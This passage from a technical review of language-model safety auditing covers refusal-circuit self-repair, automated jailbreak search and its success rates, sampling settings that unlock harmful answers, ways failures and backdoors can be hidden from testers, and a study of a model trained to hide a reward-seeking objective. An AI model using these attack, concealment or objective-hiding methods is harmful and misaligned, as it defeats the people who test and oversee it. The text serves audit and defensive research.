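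Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by removing the primary heads, so testing conditional co-ablation against their list could be circular. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list of five likely backups using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, while removing one head at a time scored 0.444.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of how much each head helped the model recover. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 test cases but averaged only 0.123. On eight other language models, removing the primary set together with heads the method selected did more damage than removing it with random heads. But averaged across model families, the method did about as well as a standard attribution method applied to the intact model (6.70 versus 6.86 times the effect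 of random heads). So its large advantage on GPT-2 small may not carry over to other tasks and models.

### Standing counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair doesn't require anything to switch on. Some components oppose others even in the intact model. If a researcher removes the component they respond to, their opposition weakens and the model seems to repair itself.

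They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the verdict. For every true statement, they made a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They could then set a core neuron's activity anywhere on a scale, using a dose λ (lambda):

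activity = midpoint + λ × (activity on this statement − activity on its partner) ÷ 2

At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally. At 0 it carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 it behaves as it would for the partner.

On this scale, setting a neuron to zero may do more than remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it three times as strong. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +3, which triples the signal without reversing it.

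For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it supported the correct verdict at different doses. They found that a straight line usually described the response:

contribution = *a* + γ × λ

Here *a* is the contribution when λ is 0, and γ (gamma) is the slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. For example, a counterweight with *a* = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the core carries no signal. It seems to have started compensating for the lost signal, although its response to the core is the same in both cases.

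Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core could influence, and 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The components were selected for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so other parts of a model may have a different mix. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was within 9% of a component's range. These test doses lay between the original ones, so other smooth curves might have fitted as well. The response levelled off beyond −1.

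A model's weights also helped predict how strongly a component responds. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the core's output lined up with each component's input weights, and found that this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope across the four models. An auditor could use the measure to find components that respond to the core, but would need an experiment to tell counterweights from relays, because the measure doesn't give the sign of the slope.

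### Backup or counterweight?

The two accounts overlap. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup's contribution is 1 − *q*, a straight line with a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues would class it as a counterweight. A perfectly dormant backup is the special case in which the line reaches zero exactly when the primary is working normally.

When Gong and colleagues weakened the three primary heads in steps, the average harm from also removing one of the eight backups changed nearly linearly too.

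| Primary output removed | Fall in margin from also removing a backup | Straight line between the first and last results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The backup heads show no sign of a threshold at which they switch on, although averaging over many prompts and heads could hide separate thresholds. Removing one from the intact model did a little harm, so they were already supporting the right answer before the damage, and they supported it more afterwards.

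In the intact model, the 133 heads that were neither primaries nor known backups lowered the margin by 0.77 in total. After Gong and colleagues removed the primaries, these heads raised it by 0.39, a change of 1.17. The direct contribution of the eight known backups rose by 1.11, so they accounted for only about half of the combined increase.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found both kinds of repair in the same circuit, on the same type of task. When they removed ten important heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, other components restored 0.97 points of the margin. About 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the right name less, and 0.51 came from other heads and neuron blocks. Most of the rest came from the final step that rescales the model's output.

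The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters to an auditor because only a backup adds protection. Suppose two components each contribute 4 points more to refusal after the primary protection fails. One is a dormant backup, and the other is a counterweight that stops opposing refusal.

| | Dormant backup | Relaxing counterweight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution with the primary working | 0 | −4 |
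| Contribution with the primary removed | 4 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it from the intact model | none | refusal strengthens by 4 |
| Effect of removing it after the primary | refusal weakens by 4 | none |
| Conditional score, using squared effects | 16 | −16 |

Deleting the backup would weaken the model's protection against a later failure, while deleting the counterweight would strengthen refusal. Conditional co-ablation gives them opposite scores in this example. But the score uses only the size of an effect, so a counterweight whose effect went from −4 to +6 would score 36 − 16 = 20, more than the backup. An auditor should therefore also check the effect's direction in both conditions.

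Holding a component at its normal output after removing the primary can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. The backup would stay at 0 and the counterweight at −4, so freezing either would lower refusal by 4 points. This may explain a result in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Freezing eight heads chosen by a standard attribution method reduced the margin by 1.36, more than twice as much as freezing the eight known backups, though none of the chosen heads was a known backup.

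The practical disagreement is whether auditors need to disable the primary component completely. If responses are linear, weakening it slightly should reveal which components will take over. In the GPT-2 data above, multiplying the change at 25% by four predicts a total change of 0.060, close to the observed 0.057. If a backup activates only past a threshold, a small disturbance may not reveal it. Ahmad and colleagues found linear responses in a true-or-false task, but refusal could still involve thresholds.

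### Which components should an auditor remove first?

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set of heads, and trying every possible set would take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 487,344 possible sets of three. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and about 178 million sets of three. Gong and colleagues needed six minutes on one processor to score all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B for a single primary set, so trying every set of three would take about 2,000 years at that rate.

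An auditor could start by looking within the compact refusal circuits for components that contribute strongly to refusal but whose removal leaves most refusals intact, because something else must then be compensating for them. The auditor shouldn't use a whole circuit as the primary set, because if removing it already eliminates refusal, there is no surviving protection left to find. Searching within circuits could still miss a protection that later training has masked, because removing a primary component may not reactivate it.

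None of the experiments with conditional co-ablation or the dose scale tested refusal, and the largest models in both had about 9 billion parameters. Herring and colleagues studied refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test whether other components became more important after the ablation. Refusal may also be harder to measure than choosing between two names, because a model can begin to refuse and then comply, or the reverse.

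Results from small models may exaggerate how much self-repair occurs in larger ones. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads that contributed 0.5 points to the margin. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered about a quarter of its loss. This was again a name-retrieval task, and refusal may not follow the same pattern. If it does, damage from compressing a model could weaken refusal more in a large model than tests on a small one suggest.

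Finding an internal backup also doesn't show that it protects against jailbreaks. An ablation disables only chosen components, so the rest can still compensate, but a prompt might defeat the primary protection and its backup together. An auditor could test this by running the same jailbreaks on the intact model and on a copy without the backup. If the attacks succeed more often on the copy, and the copy still handles harmless requests normally, the backup was probably stopping some of the attacks.

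## How can testers search combinations too numerous to list?

Testers who can't run every combination can draw some at random, have a program use earlier results to choose what to try next, predict the effects of large combinations from those of small ones, or look for internal activity that no test has yet produced. The best choice depends on how rare the failures are and whether they resemble anything the tester has already seen.

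| Strategy | Works best if | Tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | a fair share of combinations fail | rare failures |
| Adaptive search | new failures resemble earlier ones | isolated failures |
| Prediction from small combinations | single changes and pairs explain the rest | failures that need three or more changes |
| Coverage inside the model | failures involve known internal directions | failures that involve other activity |

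### Random sampling

Suppose one combination in 200 fails. The chance that *n* independent random draws all miss the failing ones is 0.995ⁿ, so 598 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are a thousand combinations or a trillion. If only one in 10,000 fails, the tester needs 29,956 draws for the same chance.

Masking can make a simple failure extremely rare. With twenty on/off perturbations, a failure that needs only A and B appears in a quarter of all combinations, so 11 random draws are enough to find it. If any one of the other eighteen perturbations would mask it, only one combination in about a million fails, and the tester needs about 3.1 million draws. Testing each of the 190 pairs with all other perturbations off would find the same failure.

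These numbers also hold only if a failing combination fails every time. If it fails on 40% of runs and the tester runs each draw once, the one-in-200 case takes 1,497 runs. Running each draw six times would take 3,762 runs, so it is better to use runs on new combinations and repeat a draw only to confirm a failure.

Random sampling makes no use of what the tester already knows. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, universal jailbreaks were about twelve times as common among an expert's variants as among random ones. Adaptive search is meant to gain some of that advantage automatically.

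### Search that learns from earlier attempts

Early programs of this kind imitated evolution. AutoDAN (2023) used a genetic algorithm to improve readable jailbreak templates, and Rainbow Teaming (2024) built a varied collection of prompts by selection and mutation.

Later programs let a language model choose and combine techniques. *CoP* (Composition of Principles; Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) gives an attacker model seven human-written principles for rewriting requests. The attacker picks one or more and uses them to rewrite the prompt. A judge model then scores the target's answer for harm and checks that the prompt still matches the original request. If the harm score beats the previous best, the next attempt builds on the rewritten prompt.

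The table compares this program with three earlier ones. PAIR and TAP refine prompts by trial and error, while AutoDAN-Turbo first builds a library of strategies. Brackets show the average number of queries to the target in successful attacks.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | CoP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.6% (12.1) | 35.8% (26.1) | 88.5% (5.6) | 88.8% (1.5) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 43.0% (6.5) | 57.4% (12.8) | 66.3% (2.8) | 78.0% (1.4) |
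| OpenAI o1 | 12.0% (5.0) | 14.0% (33.6) | not reported | 60.0% (4.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0% (10.0) | 0% | not reported | 38.0% (16.1) |

The query counts underestimate how many queries testers would need because they leave out failed attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if every failed attack used all 20 permitted attempts, the average was about 49 queries per success, not 16. Xiong and colleagues tested only 50 requests on that model, so PAIR's average of 10 queries comes from a single success. AutoDAN-Turbo's counts leave out the queries it needs to build its library.

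The table also can't show how much combining principles helped, because it compares whole programs that differ in other ways. Across six models, the most common successful strategy used a single principle and accounted for 12% of successes.

CoP's published algorithm starts its search afresh with each request. The system in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) carries what it learns from one request to the next. It draws on 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics collected from the internet, which make about 672 million request-tactic pairs.

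For each trial, the system draws 500 random pairs, and a small neural network estimates how likely each one is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each pair from its estimated range and picks the pair with the highest score, so it sometimes tests pairs with uncertain estimates. An attacker model turns the chosen pair into a prompt, an evaluator judges the target's answer, and the network learns from the result. The network's inputs summarise the meaning of each text, so a success with one tactic also raises its estimates for similar tactics.

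Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models, using a cautious version of the search that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has worked.

| Target | Random pairs | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

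More successes don't necessarily mean more kinds of failure. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had about five times as many successes as random pairing (4,500 versus 876), but they covered only 22% more distinct requests (1,052 versus 864). The cautious version had 1,552 successes but covered 1,321 requests. An auditor who wants a broad picture of a model's weaknesses should therefore prefer the cautious version, despite its lower success rate.

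It is also unclear whether the network learned which ingredients work together. The aggressive version narrowed its choice of requests much more than its choice of tactics, so its gain may come largely from picking requests that the target answers readily. To test this, Zymet and colleagues could compare their network with one that scores requests and tactics separately and adds the scores. Their random trials suggest that adding tactics does little by itself. The success rate fell from 25.2% with one tactic to 25.0% with three on Mistral, and from 18.3% to 17.7% on Llama 3.3.

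Some of what the network learned carried over to other models. When trained only on Mistral, the aggressive version succeeded on 25.4% of trials against Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random pairs and 45.0% when it was trained on Llama itself.

On the HarmBench benchmark, the system was given each request and could choose only the tactic. It succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. But it had up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 training trials. If random tactics had an independent 8.8% chance of success on every attempt, they would also succeed on almost every request within 150 attempts. Random selection would probably do worse than that because real requests differ in difficulty, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

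Adaptive search needs successes, or at least near misses, to guide it, so it helps little in finding a failure that appears only when every part of a combination is present.

### Predicting untested combinations

Arif and colleagues reduce the number of tests by running only the small combinations and predicting the results of the others. With three perturbations, each either off or at one of five severity levels, there are 216 possible tests: one with no perturbations, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. Their framework runs the 91 tests with at most two perturbations and predicts the results of the other 125.

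It predicts results with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the completed tests into groups with similar results, using criteria such as whether the blur is above level 2. The tree then predicts the result of a new combination from the results in the group where that combination belongs. Unlike multiplying the single-perturbation results, this method can account for interactions that appear in pairs of perturbations.

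Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running all the tests. They report an aggregate error below 7%, and more than 90% of individual predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The second figure is inflated because it includes the 91 tests used for training. When all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, a region absent from the forest's training data, the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points for one model.

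The evidence comes from four image models and one text classifier that judged whether two questions had the same meaning. None was a chat model. Blur and typing errors usually do more damage as they become more severe, but many jailbreak techniques have no obvious severity scale, and one technique can erase another. Arif and colleagues say that their framework doesn't apply when there are no meaningful severity levels, as with attacks optimised by an algorithm.

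Small combinations also can't reveal a purely three-way effect. If three changes have no three-way interaction on the additive scale, the failure rate for all three together is:

rate(ABC) = rate(AB) + rate(AC) + rate(BC) − rate(A) − rate(B) − rate(C) + baseline

Suppose the baseline is 2%, the rates for A, B and C alone are 5%, 6% and 4%, and the rates for AB, AC and BC are 12%, 8% and 9%. The formula predicts 29 − 15 + 2 = 16% for ABC. But the true rate could be 90% with the same seven results, and no predictor that uses only those results could distinguish the two cases. Arif and colleagues found that adding some three-way tests improved their predictions, and they recommend reserving part of the budget for these tests when a tester suspects three-way effects.

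A tester can also predict a system's results from those of similar systems. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested one small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. The success rate of jailbreak attacks ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% depending on the system prompt. To estimate the rate for a new configuration, their method sends it a few test prompts and finds already tested configurations that gave similar answers. It then combines those configurations' known rates with the new configuration's own results.

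With 50 test prompts instead of 2,622, the method was fairly good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of configurations, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. But comparing with other systems helps mainly when there are very few test prompts. In a separate experiment on 79 models, this comparison reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Helm and colleagues also predict only an average rate, which can hide one attack that always works.

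### Coverage inside the model

If testers can read a model's activations, they can measure how much of its safety-related activity their prompts have produced. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only activity linked to harmful requests. Counting active neurons instead works poorly because almost any new text activates new ones.

Wei and colleagues first run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record activations from its middle layers. They then use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, to get 64 directions. Some are easy to interpret, such as one that is strongest for prompts about weapons. For any set of test prompts, they calculate six coverage scores, three for single directions and three for combinations. One combination score is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions for which at least one prompt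 activates both directions. A prompt that activates 24 directions covers 276 pairs.

The table shows how much average coverage rose on three models when prompts were added to a set of ordinary harmful requests from the ORBench benchmark.

| Prompts added | Average of the six scores | Average neuron coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful jailbreaks | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| More ordinary harmful requests | +11.0% | +7.9% |
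| Reworded duplicates | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +2.7% | +43.3% |

A tester who tried to maximise neuron coverage would therefore fill the test set with harmless prompts. The six scores rank the additions much more sensibly.

Higher coverage also helped pick out successful attacks. Wei and colleagues took a pool in which 70% of the attacks had failed, and selected batches in order of how much coverage they added. After half the batches, selection by the new scores had found 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for neuron coverage. On a scale of how early the successes appeared, where random order should score about 0.5, the new scores got 0.66 to 0.70 and neuron coverage got 0.56. But somebody had already written and tried all of these attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that writing new prompts to raise coverage would find failures that other methods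 miss.

Full coverage is also weak evidence of safety. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the ordinary harmful requests covered nearly every pair of directions before Wei and colleagues added any jailbreaks, yet jailbreaks still worked. On another model, the prompt that covered the most pairs was a harmless question about protecting data from hackers. One plain prompt can also activate both directions in a pair, so covering the pair doesn't necessarily mean that a combination of perturbations was tested.

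The scores depend on the 100 prompts that define the directions. When the test prompts came from entirely different categories of harm, the average of the three combination scores fell by 34%, so prompts about a new kind of harm might add little coverage. The experiments also used models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Searching a model's possible answers

Testers may have to search a huge number of possible answers to a single prompt, because the model picks its words partly at random. With ten options for each of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10²⁰ possible answers. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines a "jailbreak oracle" as a procedure that determines whether a given model, prompt and sampling settings can produce a harmful answer with a probability above some threshold.

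The BOA program first samples ten answers in the usual way. If none is harmful, it builds a tree of partial answers, uses a judge model to rate their likely continuations, and extends the most promising partial answers. In up to ten minutes per prompt, it found harmful answers to 31 of 128 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary sampling found them for 15 prompts while processing the same number of tokens. The gap was much smaller on the 70B version, with 17 prompts for BOA and 14 for ordinary sampling.

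Changing the sampling settings had a much larger effect. By default, Llama 3.1 uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 90%. If the model gives a token that begins a refusal a 99% probability, only that token remains. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens however unlikely they are, so with *k* = 5, four other tokens remain. BOA found harmful answers to 24% of prompts on the 8B model with its default settings, but to more than 90% with every top-k setting that Lin and colleagues tried.

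They also found 30 prompts that seemed safe with the default settings but not with others, and suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the defaults. With the default settings, the search found harmful answers to 31 prompts, timed out on 89, and finished without finding any on only eight. So it must have timed out on at least 22 of the 30, and a longer search might have found harmful answers to those too, which weakens the evidence for overfitting.

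The threshold is also extremely permissive. Lin and colleagues set it at one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical answer of the same length, although they compare it to a jailbreak that appears once in 10,000 answers. If a typical answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing word for word, the threshold is one in ten billion. Many similar harmful answers could together be much more likely, but finding one doesn't show that users will ever see it.

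Top-k sampling doesn't make every model highly vulnerable. On a model with a defence called latent adversarial training, BOA found no harmful answers with the default settings and harmful answers to only 2.3% of prompts with top-k. Auditors should still treat sampling settings as a factor and test every setting that users can choose.

### Finding the responsible perturbations

Once a search finds a failing combination, the tester needs to know which parts of it matter. Suppose a model fails under eight combined perturbations, A to H, but the failure requires only C and F. The simplest method is to remove one perturbation at a time and test the model again. If the model still fails, the tester leaves that perturbation out, and if it behaves safely, the tester puts the perturbation back. After eight tests, one for each perturbation, only C and F remain.

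Repeatedly halving the set would be faster if the failure had one cause, but here C and F are in different halves, so neither half fails. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) describe in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, solves this by trying smaller pieces when large ones don't work. It needs only an automatic test of whether the failure is present, according to Saarland University's project page. In one early use, it took 57 tests to reduce a web page that crashed a browser from 896 lines to a single tag.

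The table applies a simple version to the example. The tester tries removing halves, then quarters, then single perturbations, without repeating any test.

| Perturbations tested | Result | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, F, G, H | safe | put back A to D |
| A, B, C, D | safe | put back E to H |
| C, D, E, F, G, H | fails | drop A and B |
| C, D, G, H | safe | put back E and F |
| C, D, E, F | fails | drop G and H |
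| D, E, F | safe | put back C |
| C, E, F | fails | drop D |
| C, F | fails | drop E |
| C | safe | put back F |

This takes nine tests, one more than removing perturbations one at a time, but removing pieces needs fewer tests when the set is larger. With 64 perturbations, two of which matter, it takes at most 22 tests instead of 64. Zeller calls the final set 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one member makes the failure disappear.

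Language models complicate this because they may not fail every time. Suppose C and F together cause a harmful answer on 40% of runs. A tester who runs each set once will often see a safe answer by chance and keep a perturbation that has no effect. A tester who removes perturbations one at a time has to recognise the failure six times, once for each irrelevant perturbation. Six runs per test give only a 75% chance of recognising it all six times, while ten runs give 96%.

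But if the baseline failure rate is 2%, ten runs of a safe set have an 18% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, which could lead the tester to discard C or F. A better test is to run 100 harmful requests under each set and count the set as failing if more than, say, 20% produce harmful answers, a threshold that easily separates a 40% failure rate from a 2% one.

Masking can mislead the tester even when every test gives the right result. Suppose B scrambles the text and G unscrambles it, but G garbles text that B hasn't scrambled. With both present, the model can read the request, and C and F make it fail. If the tester removes only B or only G, the model can't read the request and gives no harmful answer, so the tester keeps both. The procedure ends with B, C, F and G, which is a 1-minimal set even though C and F alone would make the model fail. Testing all 16 subsets of the four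 would reveal this. If G masked the effect of C and F and nothing cancelled G, the tester would have no failing set to reduce.

A failure may also have more than one cause. If A and E together cause the same failure as C and F, the procedure will find only one of the pairs. After finding C and F, the tester should go back to the original eight and remove only C. If the model still fails, another combination must also cause the failure.

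Finally, testers run the baseline, C alone, F alone, and both together on new requests to measure the interaction between C and F and check that the original failure wasn't due to chance.

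## What may an auditor conclude when no failure is found?

An auditor who finds no failure can put an upper limit on how often the system fails in tests like those the auditor ran. The limit applies to the average across such tests, so the system can still fail often under one combination of perturbations, and every time under a combination nobody tried. To conclude more, the auditor needs to know how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. Researchers estimate this by planting failures in models and asking other people, or other models, to find them.

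### The limit set by zero failures

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of tests and the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who sees *n* passes can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this "rule of three" from medical statistics to AI benchmarks. If a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, its failure rate on such requests is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. The matching lower limit is zero (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026), so a run with no failures is always compatible with a system that never fails.

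If an auditor runs three tests on each of 1,000 combinations and all 3,000 pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure rate across the combinations is below about 0.1%. For any single combination, however, the auditor has only three passes, so the upper limit on its failure rate at the same confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Both limits can hold because one combination that fails 63% of the time adds only 0.06 percentage points to the average.

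The clean run limits how many combinations can fail often. If two combinations each failed 40% of the time, the chance that all six of their tests passed would be 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so the auditor can rule out two such combinations at 95% confidence. The auditor can't rule out a single one, because it would pass its three tests 21.6% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a combination fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 clean tests, or 299,000 for all 1,000 combinations.

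The limit also applies only to the mix of inputs the auditor drew the tests from. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attacks. To make a claim about real use or real attacks, an auditor needs a separate argument that the tests resemble that use or those attacks.

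Tests are often correlated because benchmark writers produce many prompts from one template. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

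Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts with five answers each, and reported that four prompts produced at least one answer more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur notes that this gives a rate per prompt but not per answer, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

### A failure that needs five settings

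Suppose a system has twenty settings with ten values each, and fails only when five particular settings each have one particular value. If every value is equally likely, an average of one random input in 100,000 triggers the failure. A tester would need about 300,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding it, and would have a 37% chance of missing it with 100,000.

A covering array of strength four can also miss a failure that requires five dangerous values together. The array of 48,374 tests that NIST's generator produced for twenty such factors contains every group of four of those values, but not necessarily all five in one test. If its rows behaved like random tests, the chance that at least one contained all five would be about 38%. An array of strength five would guarantee that one did, but would need at least 100,000 tests. Faults this complex were rare in ordinary software,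 but nobody has shown that they are also rare in language models.

Adaptive search does no better, because an input with four of the five dangerous values gets the same safe answer as an input with none.

Even if failures are common, average results may not show which settings cause them. The table compares two rules for a system with five on/off switches. Under one rule, the system fails only if all five are on, and under the other, a parity rule, it fails if an odd number are on. The tester holds some switches on and sets the rest at random.

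| Switches held on | Failure rate, all five needed | Failure rate, parity rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3% | 50% |
| one | 6% | 50% |
| two | 12.5% | 50% |
| three | 25% | 50% |
| four | 50% | 50% |
| five | 100% | 100% |

If all five switches are needed, each extra switch held on doubles the failure rate, so a program that learns from averages can work towards the full combination. Under the parity rule, holding any one, two, three or four switches on leaves the failure rate unchanged, so a program that ranks techniques by their average success would learn nothing.

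A single parity rule is still easy to expose, because changing one of the five switches and nothing else always flips the result. Combining several parity rules removes this weakness. Suppose a system has fifty switches and fails only when 17 parity rules, each covering a different group of switches, all hold at once. It then fails on one input in 2¹⁷, or 131,072. If the groups are well chosen, holding any five switches fixed leaves this rate unchanged, and changing one switch in a safe input almost always produces another safe input. The tester therefore has nothing to guide the search until it finds a failure by chance.

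There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a rule, but someone who wants to hide a failure could build one.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no practical test will reveal. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then tell applicants, for a fee, how to guarantee approval by slightly changing their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

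One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The altered model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original would. To find even one input on which the two models differ, an outsider would have to forge a signature. The method works for any classifier, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

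The signature result applies to auditors who can only query the model. An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The trainer runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient program can then tell the altered model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data.

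Both results assume, as most modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. They also assume that the trainer deliberately hides something. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the stronger kind of backdoor is possible with other popular training methods. Like the proof about dormant backups, their theorems show that undetectable cases exist, but not how common they are.

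In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked a more hopeful question, whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. In their game, an attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a small share ε (epsilon) of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

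The defender can win by learning from the function's answers on random inputs to predict what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. The defender then compares this prediction with the actual answer. Repeating the prediction with new samples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable. Rare triggers are easier to catch because the random samples are less likely to include altered answers.

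With unlimited computing power, the defence becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of functions by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

With realistic computing power, the defence works for every type of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples, but not for every program of reasonable size if certain cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure. The functions that ordinary training produces may fall anywhere between these cases, so neither result settles whether the defence can work for a language model.

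The random trigger is an important assumption because if attackers could choose their own triggers, the defender might have no way to tell the original function from the altered one. The defender in the game also sees the suspicious input, which an auditor doesn't have before release. A monitor that checks inputs during use may therefore catch a trigger that no earlier audit could have found.

Real backdoors in language models are often much cruder. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a trigger phrase from a retrained model's weights without running it. The method often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first among tens of thousands of candidates. But an attacker who knows about the method can suppress the telltale pattern during training without weakening the backdoor.

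### How often do auditors find planted behaviours?

A search that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search reports a failure in an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. Kaur shows that a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀). If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, the odds fall to one-ninth of their previous value. If *q*₀ is instead 0.85, they fall only to two-thirds, because the search reports failures in most acceptable models too. A search in which each prompt depends on earlier answers counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

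The easiest cases are small models with a short list of inputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients. They trained one network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so its error appeared only for patients who met all three conditions. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six runs. Across the networks they tested, it did as well with predictions alone as with the weights.

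In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) planted flaws in models trained on data from real stroke patients. Using only the models' predictions, GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 24 in which the flaw affected a group defined by two or three conditions. But these groups contained 6 to 13% of patients, the models took only 25 inputs, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A failure that occurs in one case in 100,000 would be far harder to find.

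Language models have no such list of inputs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. Three teams with access to the weights and training data uncovered the aim in 1.5 to 31 hours. A fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed after more than 70 hours.

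Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights, because one of the successful teams never used the weights. Its members prompted the model until it mentioned suspicious subjects, then searched the training data for those words. The comparison is rough, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

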